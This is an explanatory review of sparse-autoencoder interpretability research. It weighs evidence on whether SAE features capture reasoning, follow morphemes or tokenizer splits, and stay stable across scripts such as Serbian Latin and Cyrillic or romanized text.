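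Ma and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to test up to 20 candidate features per configuration that hadn't responded to injected tokens. Gemini read the text that activated a feature most strongly, proposed what the feature detects, and wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text that fit the proposed pattern but contained no reasoning. It counted if it activated the feature to more than half its maximum on reasoning text. The second was a paraphrase of the reasoning passages that activated the feature most strongly. It counted if activation stayed below 5 percent of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each.

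None of the 248 features from the main configurations or the 126 from the others qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. One feature in Gemma 3 4B responded to first-person accounts containing words such as "effectively" and "thoroughly". It fired on a description of stocking a break room with coffee, but not on a plainly worded solution to a subtraction problem about stickers. Another fired on instructions of the form "to do this, you first need to", including directions for crossing a mountain pass.

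### How strong is the negative result?

The criteria are strict because Gemini could try up to 50 counterexamples of each kind, and most detectors, whatever they detect, would probably fail somewhere under such a search. The failure of every candidate reasoning feature would be much more informative if a positive control, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, passed the same procedure.

Some of the paraphrases also changed more than the wording. In the original sticker passage, the writer looks at the numbers, decides that subtraction is needed and carries it out. The paraphrase only states the method. A feature for working through a problem step by step could reasonably fire on the original but not on the paraphrase. It would then be tracking a style of writing, which is more general than any particular word but not the same as reasoning.

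Comparing two kinds of text creates a bias towards cue words, and the scoring adds to it. Each passage's score is the feature's single highest activity, so a feature that fires strongly on one "wait" can outrank one that is moderately active throughout an argument. The result therefore applies to the kind of feature this method selects, but it still matters because Ma and colleagues cite several studies that used similar contrasts to identify reasoning features.

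A group of features might track reasoning even if no single feature does, and Ma and colleagues say that their tests don't rule this out. Dalili and Mahdavi's results make this more plausible, since their groups captured families of concepts that single features divided up. In Mistral-7B, removing one group's directions at a position where the model was about to name a month cut the probability of a month name from 86 to 41 percent. But months form a small, closed set, so this result doesn't show that a group for reasoning exists.

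In the spelling experiments, when the "starts with S" feature missed "short", a probe showed that the model had the letter information. Ma and colleagues have no such reference for reasoning, so they can't tell whether the SAE missed a general representation or the model never had one. The models in these tests were also reading finished text, and a feature involved in a model's own reasoning might behave differently while the model is solving a problem.

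A small steering experiment doesn't settle the question. Strongly amplifying any of the top three candidate features in Gemma 3 12B didn't improve the model's score on either of two hard benchmarks. For one feature, accuracy on four-option science questions fell from 38 to 14 percent, which is worse than guessing. The size of the drop suggests that the intervention disrupted the model generally, so the result is little evidence of what the feature represents.

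These objections weaken the conclusion that SAEs have no reasoning features. They are a much weaker defense of the label "reasoning" for the features in the study, because most of those features responded to a few inserted tokens or failed on rewritten versions of their best examples.

### Words or token boundaries?

Both sets of experiments show that features can depend on particular words, but they don't test whether features depend on how the tokenizer splits those words. Chanin and colleagues used only single-token words and always presented them whole. Ma and colleagues changed which words a passage contained, but didn't split the same words in different ways. If inserting "wait" activates a feature, the feature could depend on either the word or the token.

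The "short" feature appears to follow the word to some extent, since it fires on both "short" and "SHORT", which the tokenizer encodes differently. A direct test would be to give the model "short" as two tokens, "sh" and "ort". A feature for the word should fire at "ort", once the model has combined the two tokens, while a feature for the single token "short" should not fire. The "starts with S" feature might fire at "sh", even though it doesn't fire when "short" is a single token.

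One mechanism requires only a hierarchy and the other only a stable cue, so both problems could occur without a tokenizer, for example in a model that read text one character at a time.

Tokenization could still influence which words become exceptions. A word with its own token has a consistent direction from the first layer, while a split word gets one only after the model combines its tokens. In early layers, an SAE should therefore absorb single-token words more often than split ones. The first-letter experiments can't test this because they contain no split words.

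## Do features follow morphemes or the tokenizer's cuts?

Tokenizers often split words at points other than morpheme boundaries, which makes morphology a useful test of what a feature follows. For example, a feature that seems to represent the past-tense ending "-ed" could follow the morpheme or the token "ed". If it follows the morpheme, it should respond to "walked" when "-ed" is a separate token (walk|ed), when the whole word is one token (walked), and when the ending straddles a token boundary (walke|d). If it follows the token, it would respond only to walk|ed.

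Researchers have found features for plurals, tense and gender, including some that work across many languages. They don't seem to have compared these three cases for the same feature.

### Scoring a split against a word's morphemes

Linguists divide "unhappiness" into three morphemes, un|happi|ness, so the word has two internal boundaries. To score a tokenizer, researchers compare the boundaries it places with these reference, or "gold", boundaries:

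precision = correct boundaries / boundaries the tokenizer placed

recall = correct boundaries / gold boundaries

The F1 score is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. The splits below are illustrative and don't come from a particular tokenizer.

| Split | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| un + happi + ness | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| un + happiness | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| unh + appiness | 0 | 0 | 0 |
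| one letter per token | 2/10 | 1 | 0.33 |
| unhappiness (one token) | undefined | 0 | undefined |

Splitting a word into single letters finds every gold boundary, so recall means little without precision. *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (Arnett and Bergen, 2024) introduced MorphScore, which measures only recall. It checks one gold boundary per word and ignores all other cuts. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux, 2025) shows that splitting "gathered" into eight letters gets a perfect MorphScore, although six of the seven boundaries are wrong.

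*Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor, 2025) introduces a newer version of MorphScore that adds a precision score. It also scores whole tokens, which is stricter than scoring boundaries. The split boo|k|s includes the correct boundary before "s", so its boundary recall is 1. But only one of the two morphemes, "s", is a token, so its token recall is 1/2.

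Words that the tokenizer keeps whole are hard to score with any of these measures. Counting them as failures penalizes a tokenizer for storing common words, while leaving them out hides how often morphemes never appear as tokens.

### How well tokenizers match morphemes

*Byte Pair Encoding is Suboptimal for Language Model Pretraining* (Bostrom and Durrett, 2020) compared BPE with another common method, called unigram. The unigram method starts with a very large set of strings instead of merging pairs, and repeatedly drops the strings whose removal least reduces how well the rest account for the training text.

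On English words with at least two morphemes, weighted by how often they occur in Wikipedia, BPE had a precision of 38.6 percent, a recall of 12.9 percent and an F1 of 19.3 percent. The unigram method did better on all three, with 62.2, 20.1 and 30.3 percent. For example, it split "tricycles" into tri|cycle|s, while BPE produced t|ric|y|cles. BPE's vocabulary contained common endings such as "-ly", but its merges usually absorbed them into larger tokens, as in fur|iously.

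A recall of 12.9 percent means only about one in eight morpheme boundaries in these words was also a token boundary. Bostrom and Durrett attribute the low recall mainly to common words that are single tokens. If an SAE is trained on ordinary English text, most suffixes in that text will therefore be inside larger tokens. If it learns a feature for a suffix, most of that feature's examples will be fused ones.

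Poelman and colleagues found a higher recall than the 2020 comparison, 62 percent for English, when they tested unigram tokenizers on large word lists in which each word counts once. The main reason is probably that such lists contain many rare words, which tokenizers have to split, though the vocabulary and gold boundaries also differed. English precision was only 30 percent, so most of the cuts fell in the wrong place.

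Across the 13 languages in that study, F1 ranged from 16 percent for Portuguese to 56 percent for Hungarian. The tokenizers were much better at separating a stem from its first suffix than at separating one suffix from the next. In German words with at least three morphemes, they cut at 89 percent of the boundaries between a stem and its first suffix and 18 percent of the boundaries between suffixes.

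This matters most in agglutinative languages, such as Turkish, which add a separate suffix for each grammatical function. "Arabaları" consists of araba ("car"), the plural suffix -lar and the accusative suffix -ı. If a tokenizer splits it into araba|ları, a plural feature would have to detect -lar inside a token that also contains the accusative suffix.

The tokenizers of widely used models score poorly on average over many languages. Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor report these results for 70 languages:

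| Tokenizer | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Llama 2 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| XGLM | 0.52 | 0.23 |

Llama 2's recall is probably high because it splits words into many small pieces. The precision figures may be too low, because the gold boundaries come from comparing each word with its dictionary form. This comparison finds the boundary in launch|ed but misses any boundary inside the dictionary form. A tokenizer that correctly separates "un" from "happiness" in the plural "unhappinesses" would therefore lose precision.

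### Does it matter where the boundaries fall?

If a model processed words equally well however the tokenizer split them, its grammatical features might not depend on the splits either. Comparisons between languages give conflicting evidence about whether models do this. In *Morphology Matters*, Park, Steimel and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs, an older kind of network than the transformer, on Bible translations in 92 languages. With BPE tokens, languages with more complex morphology tended to be harder to predict. Splitting words closer to their morphemes improved predictions and weakened the link between complexity and difficulty.

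Arnett and Bergen found that tokenizers match morphemes better in agglutinative languages, such as Turkish, than in fusional languages, such as English, in which one ending often combines several functions. The average MorphScore was 66.3 percent for agglutinative languages and 53.3 percent for fusional ones, even though models perform worse on agglutinative languages. The score also didn't predict how well models performed. The performance gap between the two groups became statistically insignificant when the researchers scaled the training data by the number of bytes each language needs to express the same content, so they attribute most of the gap to the amount of data.

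Poelman and colleagues dispute this reading. MorphScore leaves out the boundaries between suffixes, which are most common in agglutinative languages, and the two averages hide large differences within each group. For example, English had the second-highest score of all 22 languages. They also argue that it isn't fair to compare prediction scores between models with different tokenizers and test texts.

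The later study of 70 languages avoids some of these problems by using benchmark tasks, and it too found almost no relationship between alignment and performance. Alignment measured by recall explained 2.4 percent of the variation in performance, alignment measured by precision explained 0.5 percent, and better alignment went with slightly worse performance. Languages differ in so many other ways that we can't learn much from such comparisons about the effect of token boundaries alone.

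Experiments within one language are more informative. Bostrom and Durrett trained otherwise identical models on BPE and unigram tokens. The unigram model scored 89.3 on an English question-answering test, compared with 88.2 for the BPE model, and 54.4 compared with 42.1 on a Japanese one. They trained only one model per tokenizer and language. Japanese is also written without spaces, so the two methods could place word boundaries differently.

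In *Superbizarre Is Not Superb*, Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2021) kept the vocabulary of BERT, an early Google language model, and changed only how words were split into tokens. BERT's tokenizer begins "superbizarre" with the token "superb", which suggests praise, although the word is negative. The alternative separates "super" from "bizarre". The researchers trained BERT with each kind of split to classify single words, for instance by whether they came from positive or negative product reviews.

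| Source of the words | F1, standard splits | F1, splits at morphemes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 0.624 | 0.639 |
| Physics and computer science papers | 0.700 | 0.723 |
| Reddit | 0.664 | 0.701 |

The improvement came from words that occurred no more than 500 times. For more frequent words, the standard splits worked as well or better. Hofmann and colleagues explain this by saying that a model can either learn a word's meaning as a whole or derive it from the word's pieces. BERT's tokenizer splits "mobilize" into mob|ili|ze, but the word occurs 6,904 times in the English Wikipedia, so the model can learn what the whole sequence means. "Templatize" never occurs there, so the model has to derive its meaning from te|mp|lat|ize, and those pieces carry little information about it.

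These results concern BERT's predictions, not its features, and the extra training let the model adapt to each kind of split. But they suggest that a feature for a suffix might depend on the tokenizer's cuts in rare words but not in common ones.

Poor token boundaries don't prevent a model from learning grammar. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, followed Pythia and OLMo models, which use BPE, through training. By the end, the models gave correct forms, such as "books" after "I love", roughly 30 to 35 times the probability of incorrect ones. In the Pythia models, this preference began to develop within about 100 million tokens of training. But a model could learn these preferences separately for each common word, so good grammar is not evidence of a general plural or past-tense feature.

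### Features for number, tense and word structure

The labels "plural feature" and "past-tense feature" are ambiguous. A "past-tense feature" could follow the token "ed", the letters "ed", the suffix "-ed" or past tense itself. Past-tense verbs include "went", which doesn't have the suffix, and the letters also appear at the end of the noun "bed".

Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaLens*, searched SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B for features that respond to 145 linguistic phenomena, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese. For each one, they prepared 50 sentences containing the phenomenon and a minimally edited version of each without it. "I like these books", for example, became "I like these book". They scored features on two questions:

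- When the feature is off for the edited sentence, how often does adding the phenomenon turn it on?
- When the feature is on for the original sentence, how often does removing the phenomenon turn it off?

For English morphology, the selected features averaged 0.73 on the first question and 0.80 on the second, compared with 0.79 and 0.87 for syntax. All four averages are probably too high, because the researchers chose and scored the features using the same sentences.

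Common plurals such as "books" are usually single tokens, so a feature that passes this test for many nouns can't depend on a separate "s" token. This is fairly good evidence that some plural features work even when the noun and its plural ending share a token. But the scores combine all the words in a set, however they are tokenized, so a feature could score well while missing every plural that the tokenizer splits badly.

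It's also unclear how much the model uses these features. Jing and colleagues strengthened past-tense features while the model wrote text, and another language model judged whether the past tense became more prominent. It did in 12 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for randomly chosen features. Switching off the past-tense features made the past tense less prominent in 48 percent of cases, compared with 44 percent for the random ones. The paper describes clear causal effects for all the features it tested this way, which seems too strong for the past-tense features.

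The layer affects which kind of feature is likely to appear. *SLAM* (2026) examined 104 phenomena, most of them from LinguaLens, in models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Features for prefixes and suffixes were concentrated in the first seven or eight layers. Features for tense and sentence structure tended to peak later, around layers 13 and 14 in the smaller model and between layers 9 and 22 in the larger one. Token identity makes up much of the vector in early layers, so a feature labeled "adverbial suffix" there is more likely to depend on particular tokens, such as "ly", than a tense feature from the middle of the model is.

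The clearest evidence that a model uses a grammatical feature comes from plurals. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and traced how the model produces "is" or "are", and similar verb pairs, after phrases like "the men in the park". They found features for plural nouns, for plural subjects and for producing a plural verb. Removing the plural features from the noun made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them made it produce plural ones. Results were similar in two larger models.

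"Men" is plural but has no plural suffix, so a feature that marks it as plural can't be following a token "s" or even the letter "s". Such a feature is closer to the grammatical category than to any morpheme. The corresponding singular features had weaker effects, which Solinsky and Pakhomov take to suggest that Pythia-70M marks nouns as plural and treats singular as the default. They also found that some plural features on nouns had no effect on the verb, so a feature can track number accurately without contributing to this behavior.

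### Grammatical features that several languages share

Comparing languages is a stronger test of whether features are tied to tokens, because English and Turkish mark plurals with completely different strings. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B and tested them on 23 languages. They trained a separate linear probe in each language to detect each grammatical property, such as number, gender or tense, in a sentence. They then identified the 32 features that most influenced each probe.

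The overlap between these sets reached 50 percent for the same property in different languages, which means that two sets of 32 shared about 21 features. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. The sets for different properties, such as masculine gender and singular number, overlapped by 13.9 percent on average. Some of that overlap is expected, since many languages express gender and number in a single ending.

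Removing every feature that at least two languages shared reduced the probes' average accuracy for Llama-3-8B to 61 percent, close to chance. Removing only the quarter shared by the most languages reduced it to 64 percent. A large drop isn't surprising, since the researchers had chosen the features for their influence on the same probes, but the results show that a small, multilingual group accounts for most of the effect.

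They also changed single features while Llama-3-8B was translating between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation without affecting the other properties, although some properties required changing more than one feature. The same feature could therefore affect words that have no tokens in common.

This is strong evidence that some features represent grammatical categories rather than particular tokens. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the tokenizer's cuts, because the probes and the search for features used the sum of the vectors at all positions in a sentence. A plural feature might fire on the suffix, on the last token of the noun, or on a nearby word such as "many" that shows the noun is plural. If the feature missed nouns that the tokenizer split badly but fired on the verbs that agreed with them, the sum could still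 look the same.

Linear probes have a similar limitation. A probe can distinguish singular from plural sentences using one weighted sum of a model's activations. The analogies described earlier, such as coding − code + dance = dancing, also suggest that adding a suffix shifts a word's vector in a fairly consistent way. If a suffix has a single direction, an SAE could easily learn one feature for it. But a probe can also succeed by adding up many weaker cues, each tied to particular words or tokens. Ruling this out would require training the probe on words that the tokenizer splits one way and testing it on different words that are split another way.

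### Labels that confuse word pieces with endings

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* includes a feature from layer 13 of Llama 3.2 1B with a label about Russian word endings. The paper lists the feature's tokens as ль, га, Александ, ров, на, Г, ир and я. Some of these can end a Russian word, but Г is a capital letter and Александ is the beginning of the name Aleksandr.

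Two of the other tokens, "Александ" and "ров", show how little these pieces have to do with morphology. Together they form the surname Aleksandrov, which consists of the name Aleksandr and the suffix "-ov". The tokenizer splits it one letter too early, so the "r" of the name ends up with the suffix. "На" and "я" can be endings, but they are also the words for "on" and "I".

The paper looks for features that fire on more than 10 percent of the tokens in one language and less than half as often in every other. A feature that fires this often in Russian is more likely to respond to pieces of Russian words in general than to a particular ending or grammatical case. Because Russian words tend to be long and have many forms, the tokenizer often splits them, and many of the pieces will look like endings to a labeller.

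The paper's labels still had a median accuracy of about 75 percent in its automatic tests, where guessing would give 50. A label about Russian endings could pass such a test if many of the inactive examples weren't in Russian.

Even a token that matches an ending may not correspond to one grammatical function. Dawidek (2026), in *The Limits of BPE Tokenization in Polish*, argues that BPE preserves frequent strings such as "-y" and "-ich", but not the grammatical forms they belong to. The "y" at the end of "ustanawiamy" ("we establish") is part of a verb form that marks person, number and tense. The same letter marks the plural in "koty" ("cats") and a masculine singular adjective in "dobry" ("good"). A feature for the token "y" would mix all of these. Dawidek's study is qualitative and doesn't examine activations, but it explains why a consistent token can make a poor grammatical feature.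 It also explains why case would be a demanding test, because case endings are short and many have several uses.

### A direct test

There appears to be no published study that scores SAE features directly against gold morpheme boundaries. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) comes closest, with a measure of how varied the endings of a feature's top k tokens are:

suffix diversity = number of different three-letter endings / k

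If ten tokens all end in "ing", the diversity is 0.1. A low value suggests that the feature follows an ending, but the measure is based only on spelling. "King" and "string" count the same as "walking", and a past-tense feature that fires on "went", "saw" and "ran" would appear to have no morphological pattern.

A better experiment would present the same suffix with different token boundaries and compare it with words that only appear to contain it. For "-ness", at least four hypotheses about what a feature follows predict different results. The splits are again illustrative, and the last three columns assume that the model has combined the tokens of any split word.

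| Input | Token "ness" | Letters "-ness" | Suffix "-ness" | Nouns for qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dark + ness | fires | fires | fires | fires |
| darkness (one token) | silent | fires | fires | fires |
| darkn + ess | silent | fires | fires | fires |
| har + ness | fires | fires | silent | silent |
| harness (one token) | silent | fires | silent | silent |
| warmth | silent | silent | silent | fires |

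The experiment would use two sets of words. The first would contain common words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, each presented in all three versions. This keeps the word constant but gives the model unfamiliar input. The second would contain rarer words that the tokenizer already splits, some at the morpheme boundary and some elsewhere. These splits are natural, but the words differ, so the researcher would have to match them for frequency, length and number of tokens. Frequency is especially important because BERT handled common words well even when they were badly split.

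To avoid choosing a feature that happens to fit the test words, the researcher would select it using half of the words and score it on the rest. The score would be based on the feature's activity at the last token of each word, where the model assembles the whole. The simplest measure of dependence on the tokenizer is the difference in how often the feature fires:

Δ = (share of aligned words that activate it) − (share of misaligned words that activate it)

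If a feature fires on 90 of 100 aligned words and 85 of 100 misaligned ones, Δ is 0.05, so token boundaries hardly affect the feature. If it fires on only 10 of the misaligned words, Δ is 0.80, and the feature probably depends on the token.

A large difference, or a feature that unexpectedly stays inactive, could also occur because the model failed to reassemble the word. Splits at morpheme boundaries aren't always easier for the model. In the earlier experiments on split words, Llama2-7B handled ad|vanced much better than advance|d. The researcher should therefore use a probe to check whether the model reassembled each word, and report results separately for successes and failures.

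The other possible explanation is feature absorption, in which a feature for "darkness" fires in place of the "-ness" feature on that word. Absorption is the likelier cause if the "-ness" feature doesn't fire on a few common single-token words but fires on others. If it fires on none of them, it probably tracks the token rather than the morpheme.

Turkish would allow a harder version of the same test. Its plural suffix is -lar after some vowels and -ler after others, as in "arabalar" ("cars") and "evler" ("houses"). A feature for the morpheme should fire on both forms and on a token such as "ları" that combines the plural with another suffix, while a feature for a single token or spelling would miss some of these cases.

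The evidence so far suggests the result would depend on the layer and the word. Number and tense features from the middle layers would probably pass the test on common words, since they already work for irregular forms and across languages. Suffix features from the first few layers seem much more likely to fail, as do any features on rare words whose pieces give the model little information about the word.

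## Do the same features fire when a sentence is written in another script?

Switching a text to another alphabet is a more drastic test than moving a suffix boundary because it replaces nearly all the tokens. Serbian can be written in Latin or Cyrillic letters without changing the words. Two studies of Serbian found that, in larger models, most features active at the end of a sentence stay the same when the alphabet changes. A study of other languages converted into Latin letters found almost the opposite. These results are compatible because the studies counted different features, but none isolates the effect of the tokenizer.

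### One language with two alphabets

When Serbian text is changed from Latin to Cyrillic script, "škola" (school) becomes "школа", and "ljubav" (love) becomes "љубав", with a single letter replacing "lj". Karne's first study, from March 2026, describes the two versions as sharing no tokens. That can't be quite right, because both use the same digits and punctuation marks.

That study used 30 triplets, each with a short sentence, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Karne used Google Translate to translate the English versions into Cyrillic Serbian, then applied the conversion rules to get the Latin versions. Karne ran the sentences through five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

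The average overlaps given earlier, 0.58 for the same sentence in both scripts and 0.28 for unrelated sentences, hide a large effect of model size:

| Gemma 3 model | Same sentence, two scripts | Paraphrase, both Latin | Unrelated, both Latin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 1B | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 4B | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| 12B | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| 27B | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

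In the smallest model, the features that fire for the same sentence in two scripts overlap about as much as those for two unrelated sentences in one script. In the largest model, they overlap three times as much as those for unrelated sentences. Karne concludes that changing the script disturbs the features less than paraphrasing does, but this holds only in models with at least 4 billion parameters.

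A sentence in one script and its paraphrase in the other still overlapped by 0.47. Karne takes this as evidence against memorization, since training text would rarely contain that combination. Unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts also overlapped more than unrelated Serbian and English sentences (0.28 versus 0.19). Some features may therefore mark text as Serbian in either alphabet, although the gap narrowed to 0.05 in the largest model.

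### Separating script from wording, language and meaning

Karne's larger study used 300 sentences from a translation benchmark, drawn from news, children's textbooks and travel writing. Each sentence appeared in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts, along with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length. The study changed one property of the text at a time and examined all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B.

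In one middle layer, a text had about 22 active features. The last column shows how many shared features each average overlap corresponds to, assuming every text has 22 active features.

| Comparison | What changes | Overlap | Shared, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic | Script | 0.73 | 19 |
| English and reworded English | Wording | 0.63 | 17 |
| Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | Language | 0.50 | 15 |
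| English and reworded Russian | All three | 0.39 | 12 |
| English and unrelated Russian | All three, and meaning | 0.13 | 5 |

Russian and Serbian Cyrillic use mostly the same letters and have many similar words, so they should share more tokens than Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin do. But their features overlap less. These features evidently depend more on a sentence's words and language than on its tokens.

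The overlap between English and reworded Russian peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. This is better evidence that features track meaning than the 0.73 overlap between Serbian sentences written in two alphabets. The Serbian versions have the same words and pronunciation, so a feature that tracks a particular word in either alphabet would count as shared. This is much less of a problem between English and Russian, although the paraphrases kept names, numbers and technical terms.

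The same pattern appeared in Llama-3.1-8B, which has a different tokenizer and a different kind of SAE, but the script overlap was only 0.48. In Gemma, a dictionary with 16 times as many features also lowered the overlaps but did not change their order. The order of the overlaps is therefore more trustworthy than their exact values.

### Is the last token just a full stop?

Both studies use only the features at the last token, and neither reports what that token is. It is probably a full stop, since 19 of the 20 English example sentences that the larger study prints in full end in one. Translators would normally keep the full stop, and converting between alphabets doesn't change it. If the last token is a full stop, the two versions of a sentence have the same token at the one position the study measures, even though nearly all the earlier tokens differ.

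The results for individual layers fit this explanation. The overlap between English and reworded Russian falls in the first layer or two, then climbs to its peak. When both texts end in a full stop, their vectors start out almost identical and separate as attention brings in the rest of each sentence. If one text ended in an English word and the other in a Russian word, the overlap would start too low to fall much.

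Shared full stops can't account for most of the overlap, though they could activate some of the same features. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists eight features whose labels describe sentence-ending punctuation or sentence boundaries. But the unrelated sentences presumably end in full stops too, and they share only about 5 features out of 22, compared with 12 for English and reworded Russian. The other seven shared features must reflect something about the sentence.

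Unsurprisingly, a full stop's vector contains this information, since attention can reach the whole sentence from there. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment on GPT-2 that set the vectors of almost all tokens except full stops and question marks to zero. From layer 7 onwards, the model still answered questions about the text well. In a Gemma model, this worked at only three layers. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, also found that punctuation carries a lot of context, and that removing commas and other minor tokens made models perform worse.

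The Serbian studies are limited as evidence about tokenization because they compare features at the full stop, a token that both versions of a sentence share. Similar features fire there after the model reads differently tokenized text, but this doesn't tell us which features fire on "škola" and "школа" themselves, where the tokens differ. Even a token-in-context feature, such as one that fires on a full stop after a sentence about sport, could fire in both scripts.

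The result doesn't seem to be entirely due to the last token, because the order of the four main comparisons stayed the same when Karne averaged over all positions. But the overlaps then varied erratically between layers and were no longer clearly above their baselines. A cleaner check would remove the final punctuation, or compare features at the last token of each word.

### Do the labels hold in Serbian?

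The larger study also tested whether a feature's label predicts when it fires. Karne selected features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and took their labels from Neuronpedia. A language model then removed labels about spelling, formatting or a particular language, leaving labels about content, such as "airport" or "political leaders". A feature that tracks the content its label describes should also fire on the Serbian versions, so Karne counted a miss whenever one didn't.

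| Layer | Reworded English | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features failed to fire on Serbian text about four times as often as on reworded English (30.1 percent on average, versus 7.3 percent). They missed Cyrillic text 1.35 times as often as text in Latin script, though the two rates were almost equal at layer 16. Labels from a second language model gave nearly the same ratios. The gap also grew with depth in smaller Gemma models, and near the output of the 1-billion-parameter model, the features missed Serbian nine times as often as reworded English.

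The selection procedure exaggerates the gap between languages because every feature had to fire on the English original, which made it more likely to fire on reworded English too. Karne therefore treats the sizes of these gaps as upper bounds. The Serbian miss rate at layer 53 is only about twice as high as that of the Russian original. The comparison between the two scripts doesn't have this problem, because Karne used neither Serbian version to select features.

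A miss also doesn't always mean that a feature failed to detect its concept. Karne checked 60 misses by hand. The labels at least partly described the features' strongest examples in 92 percent of cases, but the labeled concept was at least partly present in the missed sentence in only 58 percent. For example, a feature labeled "emergency preparedness" fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about prisoners' demands but not on the Cyrillic one, and not firing is more consistent with that label. A feature labeled "mice" didn't fire on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about mice that no longer had diabetes, which looks like a real failure.

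The test covers only the last token, so even the "mice" feature may have fired earlier in the sentence, at the word for mice. The test also records only whether a feature is active, not how strongly. In the middle layer that Karne examined, the median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, so a 40 percent fall in activity would have made it silent. The miss rates therefore don't measure how often a monitor that checks every token would fail. They do show that the labels can hide a difference between scripts, since the two Serbian versions have the same content.

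The label filter adds to the doubts about the last token. At layer 16, a feature fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase in 4,777 cases. Only 22 percent of these (1,072) involved features with content labels, compared with 48 percent at layer 53. Much of the overlap that Karne attributes to meaning comes from features whose labels describe something else. Some of those labels are probably wrong, but punctuation features would produce the same pattern.

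### The opposite result for romanized text

In April 2026, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues reached a much more negative conclusion in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They used standard software to romanize text in languages such as Hindi, Russian and Chinese, converting it into Latin letters. They then compared the features associated with each language in its usual script and in romanized form.

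Verma and colleagues found these features with a method introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*. It computes an entropy like the token entropy described earlier, but over languages, so a feature that fires in only one language scores 0. They kept features that had low entropy and were active in at least 98 percent of one language's examples and on at least 10 percent of that language's tokens.

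Repeating the whole selection for the romanized text gave a set of features whose overlap with the original-script set was typically below 0.3. The overlap between romanized text and English was close to zero. Removing accents from text already in Latin letters also changed most of the set. In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap of SAE features stayed low at every layer, so different token embeddings at the start weren't the only cause.

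Shuffling the words in each sentence had much less effect than romanizing them. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese, the overlap often exceeded 0.7. Since shuffling destroys grammar but keeps most tokens, while romanization does the opposite, the features in this study seem to follow characters or tokens much more than sentence structure.

Verma and colleagues argue that the models understand romanized text but process it separately. To support this, they scored translations into English by their similarity to reference translations. Llama-3-8B scored 0.67 on romanized Russian and 0.75 on ordinary Russian, so unfamiliarity with romanized text is an unlikely explanation for Russian. It is a plausible explanation for other languages, since the same model scored 0.42 on romanized Hindi versus 0.72 on ordinary Hindi, and 0.14 on romanized Japanese versus 0.67 on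 ordinary Japanese.

### How both results can be true

The studies disagree mainly because they selected different features. Karne counted every feature active at the last token, while the romanization study counted only features that fire throughout one language or a few. That selection removes the features most likely to track concepts across scripts. For example, a feature that fires on mentions of earthquakes in every language would fail the study's entropy test, and it would also fail the 98 percent rule because most passages don't mention earthquakes.

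The same activity could produce either high or low overlap, depending on which features are counted. Suppose a sentence has 22 active features in each script, of which 19 are shared and three are specific to that script. The overlap of all active features is 19/25, or 0.76. If a researcher keeps only the script-specific features, the overlap is zero.

Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* suggests that real dictionaries are divided in roughly this way. It describes SAEs for a model designed to handle more than 70 languages. At one late layer of the model's main version, about 76 percent of 16,384 features fired broadly across scripts and languages. About 6 percent were specific to a script, roughly four times the 1.4 percent that were specific to a language. The exact shares depend on cutoffs that the researchers didn't vary, and Irish and Welsh account for half of the language-specific features.

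The cutoffs in the romanization study also make the feature sets look more different than the underlying activity is. Under the 10 percent rule, a feature that fires on 12 percent of ordinary Hindi tokens and 9 percent of romanized ones would be included only in the ordinary Hindi set, so it would count as a difference even though it fires in both scripts.

How natural the text is probably matters too. Unlike the two forms of Serbian, software-generated romanization follows rules that people often ignore when they type. Versions without accents can also lose information, such as the tones in Chinese. A model may have been trained on little such text, even if it can partly interpret it.

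Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *RomanLens*, found that romanized words can work almost exactly like words in their usual script. They prompted Gemma 2 9B to translate a word from Hindi into Italian and took the vector at the word's last token. They then inserted it into a prompt about a different word to see whether the model would produce the Italian for the first word instead. At every layer, the probability of this was nearly the same whether the Hindi word was in its own script or in Latin letters.

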